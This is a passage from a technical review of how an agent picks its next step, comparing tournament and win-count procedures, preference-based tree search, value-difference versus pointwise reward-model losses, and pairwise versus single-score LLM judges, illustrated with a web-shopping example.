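With probability at least 1 − δ, the full rule returns a step that would win at least a 1/2 − ε share of its comparisons with the best step. This guarantee assumes that the steps have a true ranking and that the judge favours the higher-ranked step in every pair. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of methods that learn from noisy comparisons, adds that the original proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the favourite wins in either of those pairs.

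Repeating a comparison can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the judge misreads a menu label, a hundred identical calls may return the same wrong verdict. Zhang, Han and colleagues vary the prompt between repetitions, which may help.

Win counts can handle a judge that consistently gets one pair wrong better than a knockout can. Suppose the judge always prefers click B to the better click A, but A beats the other three clicks. A still has the highest count if no rival wins more than two matches, whereas in a knockout A is eliminated whenever it meets B. Win counts are not safer in every case, though, because the guarantees for the two methods rest on different assumptions. For knockouts, Chen and colleagues assume that the judge does better than chance on every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. For win rates, they assume that some correct solutions have a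 higher average win rate than every incorrect one. They note that neither assumption implies the other.

### Cycles

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can come from ordinary noise as well as from changing criteria. If three clicks have a true order and the judge gets each pair right independently with probability p, it produces a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is about 15% for p = 0.82.

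When A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the candidate with the bye always wins a knockout. If the program compares A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it compares B and C first, B wins and then loses to A. The program never makes the third comparison, which would reveal the cycle.

The cycle shows up in the win counts as a three-way tie, with one win for each click. The program then has to break the tie at random, repeat the three comparisons, or use a pointwise scorer.

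Some cycles are harmless. A click that beats every other click, known as a Condorcet winner, wins under either procedure, however its rivals compare with one another. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves a related result for groups with several acceptable responses. Suppose B candidates are unacceptable and the judge always prefers an acceptable candidate to an unacceptable one. Each acceptable candidate then has at least B wins and each unacceptable one at most B − 1, so the candidate with the most wins must be acceptable. A knockout also selects an acceptable candidate, since an acceptable candidate can lose only to another acceptable one.

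Cycles seem to be uncommon in practice. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had language models compare whole solutions to mathematics, chess and exam questions, with each judge considering one aspect, such as logical soundness. Between 89% and 98% of triples were free of cycles, depending on the aspect and the model. Coin flips would leave 75% of triples free of cycles, so these rates are less impressive than they sound. By the formula above, independent errors on roughly 3% to 12% of pairs would be enough to explain the remaining cycles. The comparison is approximate because these judges could also express no preference.

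### Preferences inside a tree search

An agent that plans several steps ahead has to make such choices at many states. Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, gave an early method for doing this without numerical rewards. At each state, their algorithm keeps a table of how often each action has beaten each other action. From this it calculates an optimistic win rate for every pair:

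$$u_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{m_{ij}}+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\ln t}{m_{ij}}}.$$

m is the number of times actions i and j have been compared, and w is the number of those comparisons that i has won, so the first term is i's win rate against j. The second term is larger for pairs that have been compared less often. In that term, t is the number of preferences observed so far and α controls the amount of exploration. The algorithm selects an action that could still be the Condorcet winner, together with its strongest competitor. It explores both, compares the results, and passes the better one up to the previous state.

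Because the search follows two actions at every state, the number of simulated continuations grows exponentially with depth. On the 8-puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles, the method won about as often as a standard search that received numerical values, and its performance was less sensitive to its settings.

Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, criticised the amount of computation this requires. With ten actions, the earlier method needs 45 comparisons for a first complete estimate, while a standard search needs ten visits. The earlier method also builds a tree of 2ⁿ − 1 states where a standard search follows one path of n states. For n = 10, that is 1,023 states and 512 simulated continuations.

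Their own algorithm runs one continuation at a time and compares its result with stored results from earlier ones. It rates each action by its Borda score, the average chance of beating another action from the set 𝒜 available at that state:

$$B(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

Across seven video games and four computing budgets, the new method had an average rank of 1.9, compared with 3.1 for the standard search and 4.3 for the 2018 method.

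A win rate can still favour the wrong action. In one of the paper's examples, action a has results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and action b has 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. Action b wins two thirds of the comparisons, but a has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3. If the numbers were chances of success, a would be the better choice.

The method that takes less computation also requires all results to fall on one ordered scale, as game scores do. A judge that only returns "Response 1" or "Response 2" doesn't provide such a scale, so a web agent using one couldn't reuse old results this way. Joppen and Fürnkranz also warn that Borda scores from different states are not comparable.

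### Knockout against win counts in practice

Most of the available measurements are for whole solutions, and they show small differences between the two procedures. *Reward Reasoning Model* tested both on eight solutions to each problem from MATH. The knockout used seven comparisons per problem, while the other procedure compared all 28 pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with and without a majority vote over eight verdicts on each pair.

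| Procedure | 7B judge | 7B judge, eight votes | 32B judge | 32B judge, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 88.2 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Every pair, Elo ratings | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 90.5 |

Making four times as many comparisons improved results by at most 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues also found minor differences on a set of graduate-level science questions, and neither procedure was consistently better. With 16 candidates, comparing each with four or five random opponents worked about as well as comparing it with all 15 others.

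The draw matters somewhat more. Guan and Du reran their knockouts with five random brackets and describe the effect as small, but accuracy on one competition test of 93 problems ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%. That range is wider than the method's 3.2-point lead over judges that approved or rejected each solution separately. Guan and Du explain that the draw usually matters little because most problems have several correct candidates, a protection an agent wouldn't have if only one of its possible clicks were good.

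They also tried double elimination, which removes a candidate after its second loss. On a test of legal chess moves, it raised accuracy from 70.0% to 72.3% for one policy and from 98.7% to 99.0% for another. When the task was to choose the strongest move, double elimination helped the second policy but hurt the first.

*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) runs a tournament among mathematical solutions. In each match, a judge reads two solutions together and labels each one correct or incorrect. A solution labelled correct beats one labelled incorrect. If both are labelled correct, the program picks one at random, and if both are labelled incorrect, it eliminates both. Solutions with the same final answer are never paired, and the tournament ends early if all the remaining solutions have the same answer.

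On 500 MATH problems, this system averaged 73.0% across three policies and several numbers of candidates. A majority vote on the final answer reached 69.4%, and the best scoring model reached 66.3%. On the harder Olympiad Bench, the figures were 33.9%, 32.8% and 30.0%. Liu, Yao and colleagues didn't test the same judge with win counts, so these results don't show whether the knockout contributed to the gain. Being able to eliminate both candidates would be useful on a web page with no good click, but an agent would need a plan for when no candidates are left.

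Comparing every pair can also be worse than scoring each candidate alone. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge of four answers to each of 40 prompts. On the paper's measure of selection quality, scoring each answer separately achieved 79.8%. Comparing all six pairs achieved 68.6% and used about twice as many tokens, while comparing only four of the pairs achieved 73.2%. GPT-4.1-mini, tested on 100 prompts, had much lower results, but the three methods ranked in the same order. The paper had found large gains from forcing a comparison when there were only two answers per prompt. A judge that does well on isolated pairs may therefore still select less well than one that scores answers separately when there are more candidates.

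### Ranking every candidate in one prompt

A developer could avoid tournaments by showing the judge all five clicks at once and asking for a ranking. The judge would read the shoe page only once, so the prompt would take 8,500 tokens instead of the knockout's 32,800. The judge could also apply the same criteria to every click, and a ranked list can't contain a cycle or depend on which click gets a bye.

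Zhang, Han and colleagues reject this approach because the candidates may not fit within the model's input limit, and because language models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, a problem known as "lost in the middle".

Prompt length is a bigger problem when comparing whole solutions than when comparing clicks. Each solution may take thousands of tokens, while three more clicks add only 300 to a prompt that already contains the web page. Zhang, Han and colleagues also used GPT-3.5, and later models accept much longer inputs.

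Position effects are harder to remove with five clicks, which have 120 possible orders, than with two, which have only two. A developer could rotate the list so that each click appears once in every position, but this takes five calls and 42,500 tokens, more than either the knockout or the pointwise scorer. Rotation also leaves the same clicks next to each other, so it can't remove every effect of the order. A single ranking also puts one click first even where win counts would have tied, so it doesn't show when the choice is unclear.

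## When taking differences within one state removes error

A developer who has estimated step values can train a scorer on those values or on the differences in value between steps at the same state. Taking differences discards information about how promising each state is. This can improve the choice of step only if that information was distorting the ranking, which can happen.

### How a mix of states can reverse a ranking

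Suppose an agent shops on two pages, one with a long list of products and one with a short list. The developer labels two types of step, sorting the list by price (A) and opening the first product (B). Success is less likely on the long list whichever step the agent takes, but on both pages the probability of success is 0.10 higher after A than after B. The policy usually takes A on the long list and B on the short one, so most labels for A come from the page where success is less likely.

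| Page | Sorting (A) | Opening the first product (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Long list | 0.30 (nine labels) | 0.20 (one label) |
| Short list | 0.95 (one label) | 0.85 (nine labels) |
| Average label | 0.365 | 0.785 |

If a scorer's only input is the type of step and it is trained to minimise squared error, it learns the average label for each type. It returns 0.365 for A and 0.785 for B, so the agent opens the first product on both pages and loses 0.10 each time. Every label is correct, and adding more in the same proportions would only reinforce the wrong ranking. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

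Taking differences within a page avoids the problem. A's labels exceed B's by 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 on the long list and by 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 on the short list, so a scorer trained on these differences learns that A leads B by 0.10.

Lee and colleagues construct a similar example and identify three conditions behind the reversal: some states are more promising than others, the policy's choice of step correlates with how promising the state is, and the scorer can't represent how promising it is. A real PRM takes the whole page as input, so it can learn that long lists are hard. It makes this mistake only to the extent that it fails to learn such cues from its training data.

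Some obstacles, such as a payment card that the shop will reject, are invisible to both the scorer and the policy. They can't influence which click the policy proposes, so on average they don't favour one type of click over the other. But they add an error that all the clicks on a page share, and taking differences removes that error too.

### The model and the two losses

Lee and colleagues assume that the value of a step has two parts:

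$$Q(s,a)=f^\star(s,a)+b^\star(s).$$

The state part b* can be anything, but it must be the same for every step at a state. The scorer must be able to learn the action part f*. In the example, f* is 0.10 for A and 0 for B, while b* is 0.20 on the long list and 0.85 on the short one.

The data contain n states with m labelled steps each, and q is the label of a step. Value regression is the familiar pointwise loss:

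$$L_{\text{VR}}(f)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(s_i,a_{ij})-q_{ij}\big)^2.$$

Value difference regression compares the predicted gap with the labelled gap for every pair of steps at a state:

$$L_{\text{VDR}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{j<k}\Big(\big[f(s_i,a_{ij})-f(s_i,a_{ik})\big]-\big[q_{ij}-q_{ik}\big]\Big)^2.$$

Adding the same amount to every label at one state doesn't change the value difference regression loss, so b* has no effect on it. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same property, but value difference regression also uses the size of each gap between labels.

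A developer doesn't need to list the pairs. If e is the scorer's error on a step and ē the average error at that state, then

$$\sum_{j<k}(e_j-e_k)^2=m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(e_j-\bar e)^2.$$

Training on differences is the same as subtracting the average error at each state before squaring. With ten labels at one state, subtracting the average from each of the ten errors gives the same result as comparing all 45 pairs. The benefit comes from having several labels at the same state, and a developer can get it while still scoring each step alone.

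Subtracting the average from only the labels removes part of the error. In the example, the average label is 0.29 on the long list and 0.86 on the short one. After subtraction, A's labels are +0.01 nine times and +0.09 once, while B's are −0.09 once and −0.01 nine times. A pointwise scorer would learn 0.018 for A and −0.018 for B. These scores rank the two steps correctly, but the gap between them is only about a third of the true gap because the average depends on which steps the policy usually takes.

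These adjusted labels estimate the advantage, the measure of progress introduced earlier. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) recommend advantages for a related reason. In their example, a beam search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because the step starts from a promising state, and drops one that raises the chance by 0.20 from a weaker state. They add the advantage to the step value rather than using the advantage alone, because the search still needs a measure of which states are promising.

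State effects can be much larger than the gaps between steps. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the video game Seaquest, the average state was worth about 15, while the best two actions differed in value by about 0.04 on average. An error in one action's score equal to 0.3% of the state's value could therefore reverse their order.

*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) gives examples from mathematics in which steps in easy problems score high with little spread, while steps in hard problems score lower with more spread. The difference in level is a state effect. The difference in spread suggests that the gap between two types of step may also change from state to state, and subtraction can't remove that change.

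The model allows the gap between A and B to change, but the scorer must be able to learn those changes. Suppose A is still better by 0.10 on the long list, but B is better by 0.02 on the short one. A scorer whose only input is the type of step, trained on differences, learns the average gap of 0.04 in favour of A. It then chooses A for both lists and loses 0.02 on the short one.

### What the bounds for a finite class show

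Lee and colleagues prove bounds on each method's error that hold with high probability when training selects a scorer from a finite set. They measure the squared error that remains after subtracting each state's average from both the scores and the true values. This is the appropriate error for choosing a step because it ignores mistakes that shift all of a state's scores equally.

A bound on this error also limits the regret, which is the average value lost by choosing the scorer's favourite step instead of the best one. If the error is at most γ², the regret is at most

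$$2\sqrt{C-1}\;\gamma,$$

where C is large if the policy rarely tries some of the steps that a scorer might choose. With five equally likely steps, C is 5 and the regret is at most 4γ. A typical error of 0.02 then guarantees a regret of no more than 0.08.

The bounds on the squared error are

$$\text{VR:}\quad 2\varepsilon+\left(\frac{22F^2+4FR}{n}+\frac{18\sigma^2}{nm}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta},$$

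$$\text{VDR:}\quad \frac{8}{3}\left(\frac{7F^2}{n}+\frac{12\sigma^2+8FR}{nm}\right)\log\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

F is the largest score any available scorer can give, R is the largest label, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and |𝓕| is the number of available scorers. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Only the bound for value regression includes the term 2ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the best available scorer, including any error from the state part. In the shopping example, the best scorer that sees only the type of step has an ε of 0.038, so the bound can never fall below 0.076, however many labels the developer collects. That corresponds to a typical error of 0.28, nearly three times the gap between A and B.

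Both bounds contain an F² term, which reflects the difficulty of generalising to new states and shrinks only as the number of states grows. Labelling a hundred steps on the same page doesn't provide examples of other pages.

The FR term depends on the size of the labels. It shrinks as the number of states grows in value regression, and as the total number of labels grows in value difference regression. This matters most when the labels are much larger than the gaps between steps, as in Seaquest. With the constants above, and ignoring the small difference between the logarithms, the term is smaller for value difference regression once there are at least six labelled steps per state. The exact threshold means little, because such constants depend on the method of proof.

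In both bounds, the noise term shrinks as the total number of labels grows, but its constant is 32 for differences and 18 for absolute values. If there is no state effect and the labels are noisy, the bounds give less reason to prefer differences.

Comparing upper bounds can't prove that one method is better, since either method may do better than its bound. Lee and colleagues therefore add a theorem that separates the two methods. Their construction has two equally common states, and in each the better action is worth 0.125 more than the other. Both actions are worth 0.75 more in one state than in the other. The policy takes the better action a quarter of the time in the higher-value state and three quarters of the time in the lower-value one.

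Training can select only one of two scorers. The first has the correct gap of 0.125 between the two actions but no state effect, and its mean squared error is 0.281. The second scores the better action 0.3125 and the worse one 0.5625, and its mean squared error is 0.105. Value regression selects the scorer with the smaller error, and that scorer picks the worse action at both states. With data from 100 sampled states, the probability of selecting it is above 99.9%, and the regret stays at 0.125 even with more data.

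Value difference regression selects the right scorer if at least one sampled state has labels for both actions. This is almost certain with 100 sampled states and at least two labels at each. But the result depends on excluding the scorer that has both the right gap and the right state effect, because value regression would find that scorer too if it were available.

Differences remove only the part of the error that all steps at a state share. Without the additive model, Lee and colleagues prove that no learning method can guarantee a small regret. For any method, there is a set of true values with an expected regret of at least

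$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{C\varepsilon}+R\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2|\mathcal F|}{nm}}\right).$$

More data reduces the second part but not √(Cε). The proof uses states where every available scorer gives two actions the same score even though one is better. That error depends on the action, so subtracting a state average does not remove it.

### Why neither loss always wins

The case for differences is weaker for linear scorers, which multiply each feature of the state and step by a learned weight and add up the results. Lee and colleagues show that neither loss is always better in this setting. Taking differences removes the bias from state effects but can increase variance.

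Suppose the two pages in the shopping example are equally promising and each label has a standard error of 0.15, about what eight completions give for a step worth 0.75. The pointwise scorer averages ten labels for each type of step, so its estimate of the gap has a standard error of 0.067. Taking differences within each page gives a larger standard error, 0.112, from the same twenty labels, because each page has only one label for one of the types.

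With a true gap of 0.10 and normally distributed errors, the pointwise scorer ranks A first 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the scorer trained on differences. But a small state effect cancels this advantage. If the pages differ in promise by 0.05, the pointwise scorer's accuracy falls to 81% as well, and in the original example they differ by 0.65.

When there is no state effect, the bounds for linear scorers, leaving out constants and logarithms, are

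$$\text{VR:}\quad\frac{\sigma^2 d}{nm}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{(nm)^2},\qquad\qquad \text{VDR:}\quad\frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{nm}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{(nm)^2}.$$

Here d is the number of features, and d_C is the number of independent directions in which the features of steps at the same state can differ. The quantities α₀ and α_C are large when the scorer must learn something important from a few unusual examples. If there is a state effect, the bound for value regression also includes the approximation error ε and several other terms. One of them shrinks only as the developer adds states, even if every state has unlimited labelled steps.

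Two of the paper's examples, restated here for the shop, show how α₀ and α_C can differ. Suppose a scorer has a single feature, equal to 1 for ordinary clicks and 2 for sorting, and the policy sorts 1% of the time. If step values are proportional to this feature, every label helps the pointwise scorer learn its one weight. A scorer trained on differences learns only from pairs that contain one sorting click and one ordinary click, about 2% of all pairs. α² is then about 50 for differences and 4 for absolute values.

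The opposite happens if one feature marks sold-out pages, which make up 1% of states, and another distinguishes two equally common clicks. The pointwise scorer must learn the effect of being sold out from very few pages. That effect doesn't affect the choice between the clicks, and it cancels when we take differences. In this case, α² is about 50 for absolute values and 2 for differences.

These quantities appear only in the terms that shrink with the square of the number of labels, so they matter most for small datasets. Lee and colleagues also derive a sharper bound for value regression when there is no state effect, and the main noise term in that bound is no larger than the corresponding term for differences. The pointwise loss therefore has a statistical advantage when the scorer can represent the absolute values correctly.

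### Testing the tradeoff on artificial data

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions in an artificial problem with eight possible actions at each state. The actions correspond to the corners of a cube, and the best choice depends on which of two opposite faces the corner belongs to. At each state, the policy favours one face and chooses an action from the other with probability δ. When δ is small, few pairs include an action from each face.

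A second setting, β, controls the typical size of the state effect, with the typical size of the action part fixed at 1. Each dataset contained 200 states with eight noisy labels each. The table shows the regret of value regression minus that of value difference regression, averaged over eight versions of the problem. A positive number means value difference regression did better.

| Size of the state effect (β) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.50 |
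|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8390 | −0.0040 | −0.0007 | −0.0001 |
| 0.25 | −0.8330 | +0.0014 | +0.0033 | 0.0000 |
| 0.5 | −0.8154 | +0.0188 | +0.0157 | +0.0002 |
| 1 | −0.7472 | +0.0813 | +0.0592 | +0.0012 |
| 2 | −0.5686 | +0.2485 | +0.1978 | +0.0045 |

Without a state effect, the pointwise loss had lower regret in all eight versions for every δ above zero. Its advantage was largest when informative pairs were rare, but even at δ = 0.02 it was only 0.004. At that setting, about 30 of the 200 states would have labels for actions on both faces, which was evidently enough for differences to work fairly well. A state effect of 0.5 reversed the result, and with a state effect of 2, regret was 0.25 lower for differences than for the pointwise loss.

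When δ is zero, no state has labels for both faces, so differences can't show which face is better. The pointwise scorer can still learn this, because different states favour different faces. For this problem, having no informative pairs was much worse than having only a few.

How much the steps vary also matters less than which of their properties vary. In another test, the team kept δ at 0.02 and the state effect at zero, but changed which property of the action determined its value. When that property varied freely within each state, both losses had a regret of 0.0003. Value regression gained an advantage as the value came to depend more on the choice of face. A dataset can therefore contain many different steps at each state but few useful comparisons, for example if the candidates all scroll by different amounts and none sorts the list.

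Developers usually don't know how large the state effects are, so Lee and colleagues tried a weighted mixture of the two losses and set the weight by cross-validation. They held out whole states and chose the weight whose scorer best predicted differences within those states. Testing on absolute values would have rewarded scorers that fitted the state effect at the expense of the ranking. Whenever δ was above zero, the mixture performed about as well as the better loss. At δ = 0 it did worse, because the held-out states had no informative pairs either.

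### Choosing among language-model responses

The team also compared the losses on real text. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which included mathematics problems, programming tasks and ordinary chat. An existing reward model scored every response, and the team treated these scores as the true values. They then trained linear scorers on the language model's internal representations of the responses to 800 of the prompts and tested them on the other 200. They repeated the experiment with two other reward models.

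Each scorer had to choose the best of the 1,000 responses to a test prompt. With at least 64 labelled responses per training prompt, training on differences gave clearly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. The results were less clear with fewer than 64, and Lee and colleagues conclude that which loss is better depends on how many responses to each prompt have labels.

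This is the best evidence in the paper that differences help outside an artificial problem, but the conditions were favourable. The reward model that supplied the labels also defined the true values, so the labels had no noise, whereas step values estimated from eight completions have a lot of it. The scorers were linear and couldn't adjust the underlying language model. A fully trained PRM may represent state effects better, which would leave less error for differences to remove. The experiment also doesn't show whether state effects caused the improvement.

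### A small test in tree search

A third experiment, by Lee and colleagues, is closer to choosing steps. They took 1,000 problems from American mathematics competitions and estimated step values from tree searches with eight rollouts. They trained one group of scorers to predict these values with a squared-error loss and another on preferences between steps with the same history. For the second group, they used a Bradley–Terry ranking loss similar to Guan and colleagues', not squared differences, so the theorems don't apply to it directly.

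The regression scorers learned from exactly the steps in the preference pairs, so both groups learned from the same steps. This removes a weakness of the multi-agent experiment by Yazdani and colleagues, in which the two scorers learned from different steps.

Each scorer then guided a search on 100 test problems. With the linear scorer, the search solved 16 problems when the scorer was trained on preferences and 15 when it was trained on values. With a small neural network as the scorer, the search solved 13 and 10, respectively. A score of 15 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so neither difference is meaningful on its own. The team ran each search with only one random seed, two iterations and four candidate steps at each expansion. The results are compatible with the small gains that Guan and colleagues found, but add little support for them.

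### From whole responses to single steps

The results are harder to apply to step selection because search trees usually provide few labelled steps per state. The tree-search test considered four, and Yazdani and colleagues considered at most three. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) takes only the highest-valued and lowest-valued candidates at each depth, so a tree with ten levels gives ten pairs. All of these are far below the 64 labels at which taking differences had a clear advantage for whole responses.

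The number of labels matters because the policy may choose two steps of the same type. If it chooses A 90% of the time and B otherwise, two labelled steps include both types only 18% of the time, four include both 34% of the time, and 64 almost always do. With a small labelling budget, a developer would do better to deliberately sample different steps than to label several versions of the same click.

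Work on noisy preferences gives a reason to question comparisons within one state. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) trained scorers on 40,000 simulated preferences between whole responses. Some pairs were responses to the same prompt, and others were responses to different prompts. They then used the scorers to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Training on pairs from different prompts worked better, even though the final choice was always between responses to the same prompt.

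Sun and colleagues explain that two responses to one prompt are often similar in quality, which makes annotators more likely to prefer the wrong one. In one calculation, doubling the typical difference in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. The advantage of mixing prompts was greatest when the team deliberately paired responses of similar quality, and smaller when they paired the best response to a prompt with the worst.

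In the shopping example, however, comparing steps across pages would bring back the reversal. Of the 82 such pairs of A and B, 81 favour B because they compare B on the easy page with A on the hard one. Whether to keep comparisons within one state therefore depends on whether wrong labels or state effects are the worse problem. Pairing the best siblings with the worst reduces wrong labels while keeping the state the same.

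Label noise also affects which loss works better on preferences. Sun and colleagues trained a pointwise classifier with the preferred response in each pair as a positive example and the other as a negative one. The Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier was more robust as errors increased. This is a serious concern for step selection because, with eight completions, labels for close steps are wrong much more than 10% of the time.

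Pairwise training gave a more favourable result in *RecordRoute* (2026), which trains models to find the step that caused an agent's run to fail. With the same features and data split, pairwise training raised the rate of finding the exact step by 3.36 percentage points. But ranking the steps of one finished run is different from choosing between possible next steps at one state.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) presents a theorem that a PRM trained with a pairwise loss accepts fewer wrong steps than one trained with cross-entropy when both accept the same share of correct steps. However, the theorem assumes that pairwise training separates the scores of correct and wrong steps better, and whether it does is most of what a developer would want to know.

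Lee and colleagues prove their theorems for squared losses and scorers that read one candidate at a time. They don't analyse pairwise judges, and they leave open whether the same tradeoff holds for the Bradley–Terry loss, although state effects cancel there too. Training on pairs from the same state avoids comparing a click on an easy page with one on a hard page, whether the model being trained is a pairwise judge or a scorer that reads one candidate at a time. This is a reason to train on such pairs, but not to show the finished model both candidates together.

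## Whether judges are more reliable with two candidates than with one

The case for showing a judge both candidates depends on the claim that language models, like people, are better at comparing than at scoring. Researchers have tested this claim by giving a model the same items in both formats. Most of these tests use whole answers, and only a few use single steps.

### The argument for the easier question

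Zhang, Han and colleagues, who developed the search method C-ToT, start from Vladimir Vapnik's principle from statistical learning that one should not solve a harder, more general problem on the way to the one that matters. An agent choosing between click A and click B needs to know only which is better. Accurate scores would also show how good each click is, which the agent doesn't need to know. The team adds that people often find it easier to compare two mathematical steps than to rate each one, and that a model's scores are noisy, since rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change the answer.

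Comparing two steps is no harder in principle than scoring each one, because anyone with accurate scores can compare them. But a given model may still compare badly. When it reads two steps together, it might favour the one with the more confident explanation, which is easier than judging either step and often wrong.

### Comparing and scoring steps in a search

Zhang, Han and colleagues tested the claim on individual steps, using GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The tasks were 254 multiple-choice arithmetic problems (AQuA), 30 small Sudokus, and 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each step in that game replaces two numbers with the result of combining them. A player left with 3 and 8 can still reach 24, but one left with 1, 2 and 4 can't.

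The baseline search has the model score every candidate step and continues from the highest-scoring ones. The team changed one part at a time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with tokens per problem (in thousands) in brackets.

| Search | AQuA | Game of 24 | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 57.1 (7.0) | 34.3 (13.6) | 60.0 (30.2) |
| Comparisons | 59.0 (7.8) | 36.3 (13.3) | 65.6 (15.8) |
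| Repeated scores, majority vote | 57.6 (15.5) | 40.0 (43.1) | 66.7 (76.7) |
| Scores, earlier steps kept | 58.0 (9.7) | 39.0 (24.9) | 72.2 (25.9) |
| Comparisons, earlier steps kept | 61.4 (16.1) | 40.0 (23.5) | 74.4 (34.9) |
| Up to three comparisons per pair, earlier steps kept | 63.0 (53.7) | 41.0 (62.8) | 75.5 (93.6) |

The first two rows give the cleanest test because only the method of judging differs between them. Comparing candidates raised accuracy by 1.9, 2.0 and 5.6 points over scoring each one alone. The baseline's results had standard deviations of 2.1, 3.9 and 3.8 points across runs, so the first two gains could be noise. Most of the Sudoku gain came from the smallest puzzles, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 100%.

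Much of the full method's advantage comes from letting the search reconsider steps that lost earlier. Adding this feature to the scoring search raised its Sudoku accuracy by 12.2 points without any comparisons. When both searches kept earlier steps, comparing steps still did better than scoring them on all three tasks, but only by 1.0 to 3.4 points.

A stronger argument for comparing is that it can use fewer tokens. Scoring each step several times was 1.1 to 3.7 points better than a single comparison on two tasks and 1.4 points worse on the third, but it used two to five times as many tokens. But in a test on sorting lists, the two methods were almost equal (90.4% and 90.5% for 32 items, 86.1% and 86.6% for 64), and comparing used 13% to 18% more prompt tokens.

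Zhang, Liu and colleagues, whose self-rewarding model compares its own mathematical steps, report a much larger difference. They tested GPT-4o on choosing between two single steps and on scoring whole solutions. Its consistency was 0.84 for pairs and 0.72 for scores, and its agreement with people was 0.88 for pairs and 0.32 for scores. But the test changed the length of the text as well as the format. The agreement figures may also have different chance levels, because a guess between two steps matches a person's choice half the time, while a guess on a scale with several levels would match a person's exact score less often.

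### Whole solutions on the same scale

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison, using whole solutions to programming and mathematics problems. In one format, the model scored each solution alone from 1 to 10. In the other, it scored two solutions together on the same scale. The program then ranked the solutions by their wins, giving more weight to a win by 9 to 3 than to one by 6 to 5.

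With 16 solutions to each problem, the pairwise format raised the accuracy of the selected solution on one programming test from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 39.4% to 46.1% for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The team also had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among eight proposed fixes for each of 300 real software faults. Its choices resolved 33.3% of the faults when it compared fixes in pairs and 28.3% when it scored each fix alone. Always taking the first fix resolved 26.3%.

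The pairwise runs often used more judge calls, so the team also compared the formats with the same total number of calls. With 64 calls for writing and judging solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming with pairwise comparisons and 33% with single scores. The compute may still have differed, because each comparison requires reading two solutions.

Scoring solutions one at a time often failed because the scores clustered near the maximum. On one problem, the model gave a perfect 10 to 12 of the 16 solutions and selected one that was too slow for large inputs. When it compared solutions side by side, it identified the difference between the algorithms. The model gives numerical scores in both formats, so the advantage here comes from including a second solution.

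Part of the problem may also be how developers read the scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge's most likely score with the probability-weighted mean of all its possible scores. A judge that gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 10 a probability of 0.4 has a most likely score of 9 but a mean of 9.4. On RewardBench, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy with single scores from 84.0% to 88.0%, mostly by breaking ties.

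They then tested four judges on the same pairs of whole answers in three formats. The table shows the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, using means and the better of the results with and without a written explanation.

| Judge | One answer, one score | Two answers, two scores | Two answers, one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1 | 71.0 | 63.9 |
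| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2 | 70.8 | 69.7 |

Only GPT-4o did better when it compared two answers than when it scored each alone. Wang, Zhang and Choi think a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of the second answer. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues found a clear gain for a newer model with only 4 billion parameters. That model was judging whether code was correct, while RewardBench also includes chat and safety questions. On the hardest chat questions, GPT-4o was about equally accurate with single scores (79.8%) and comparisons (79.4%), but on reasoning questions it was more accurate with comparisons (93.6% versus 88.0%).

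These judges had no special training for the test. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct both to write solutions and to judge them, and the version trained on pairs beat the one trained on single solutions by 6.5 to 7.3 points on three programming tests. Training the judge is closer to how developers build process reward models, but the model still judged whole programs rather than individual steps.

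### Winners when the scores barely differ

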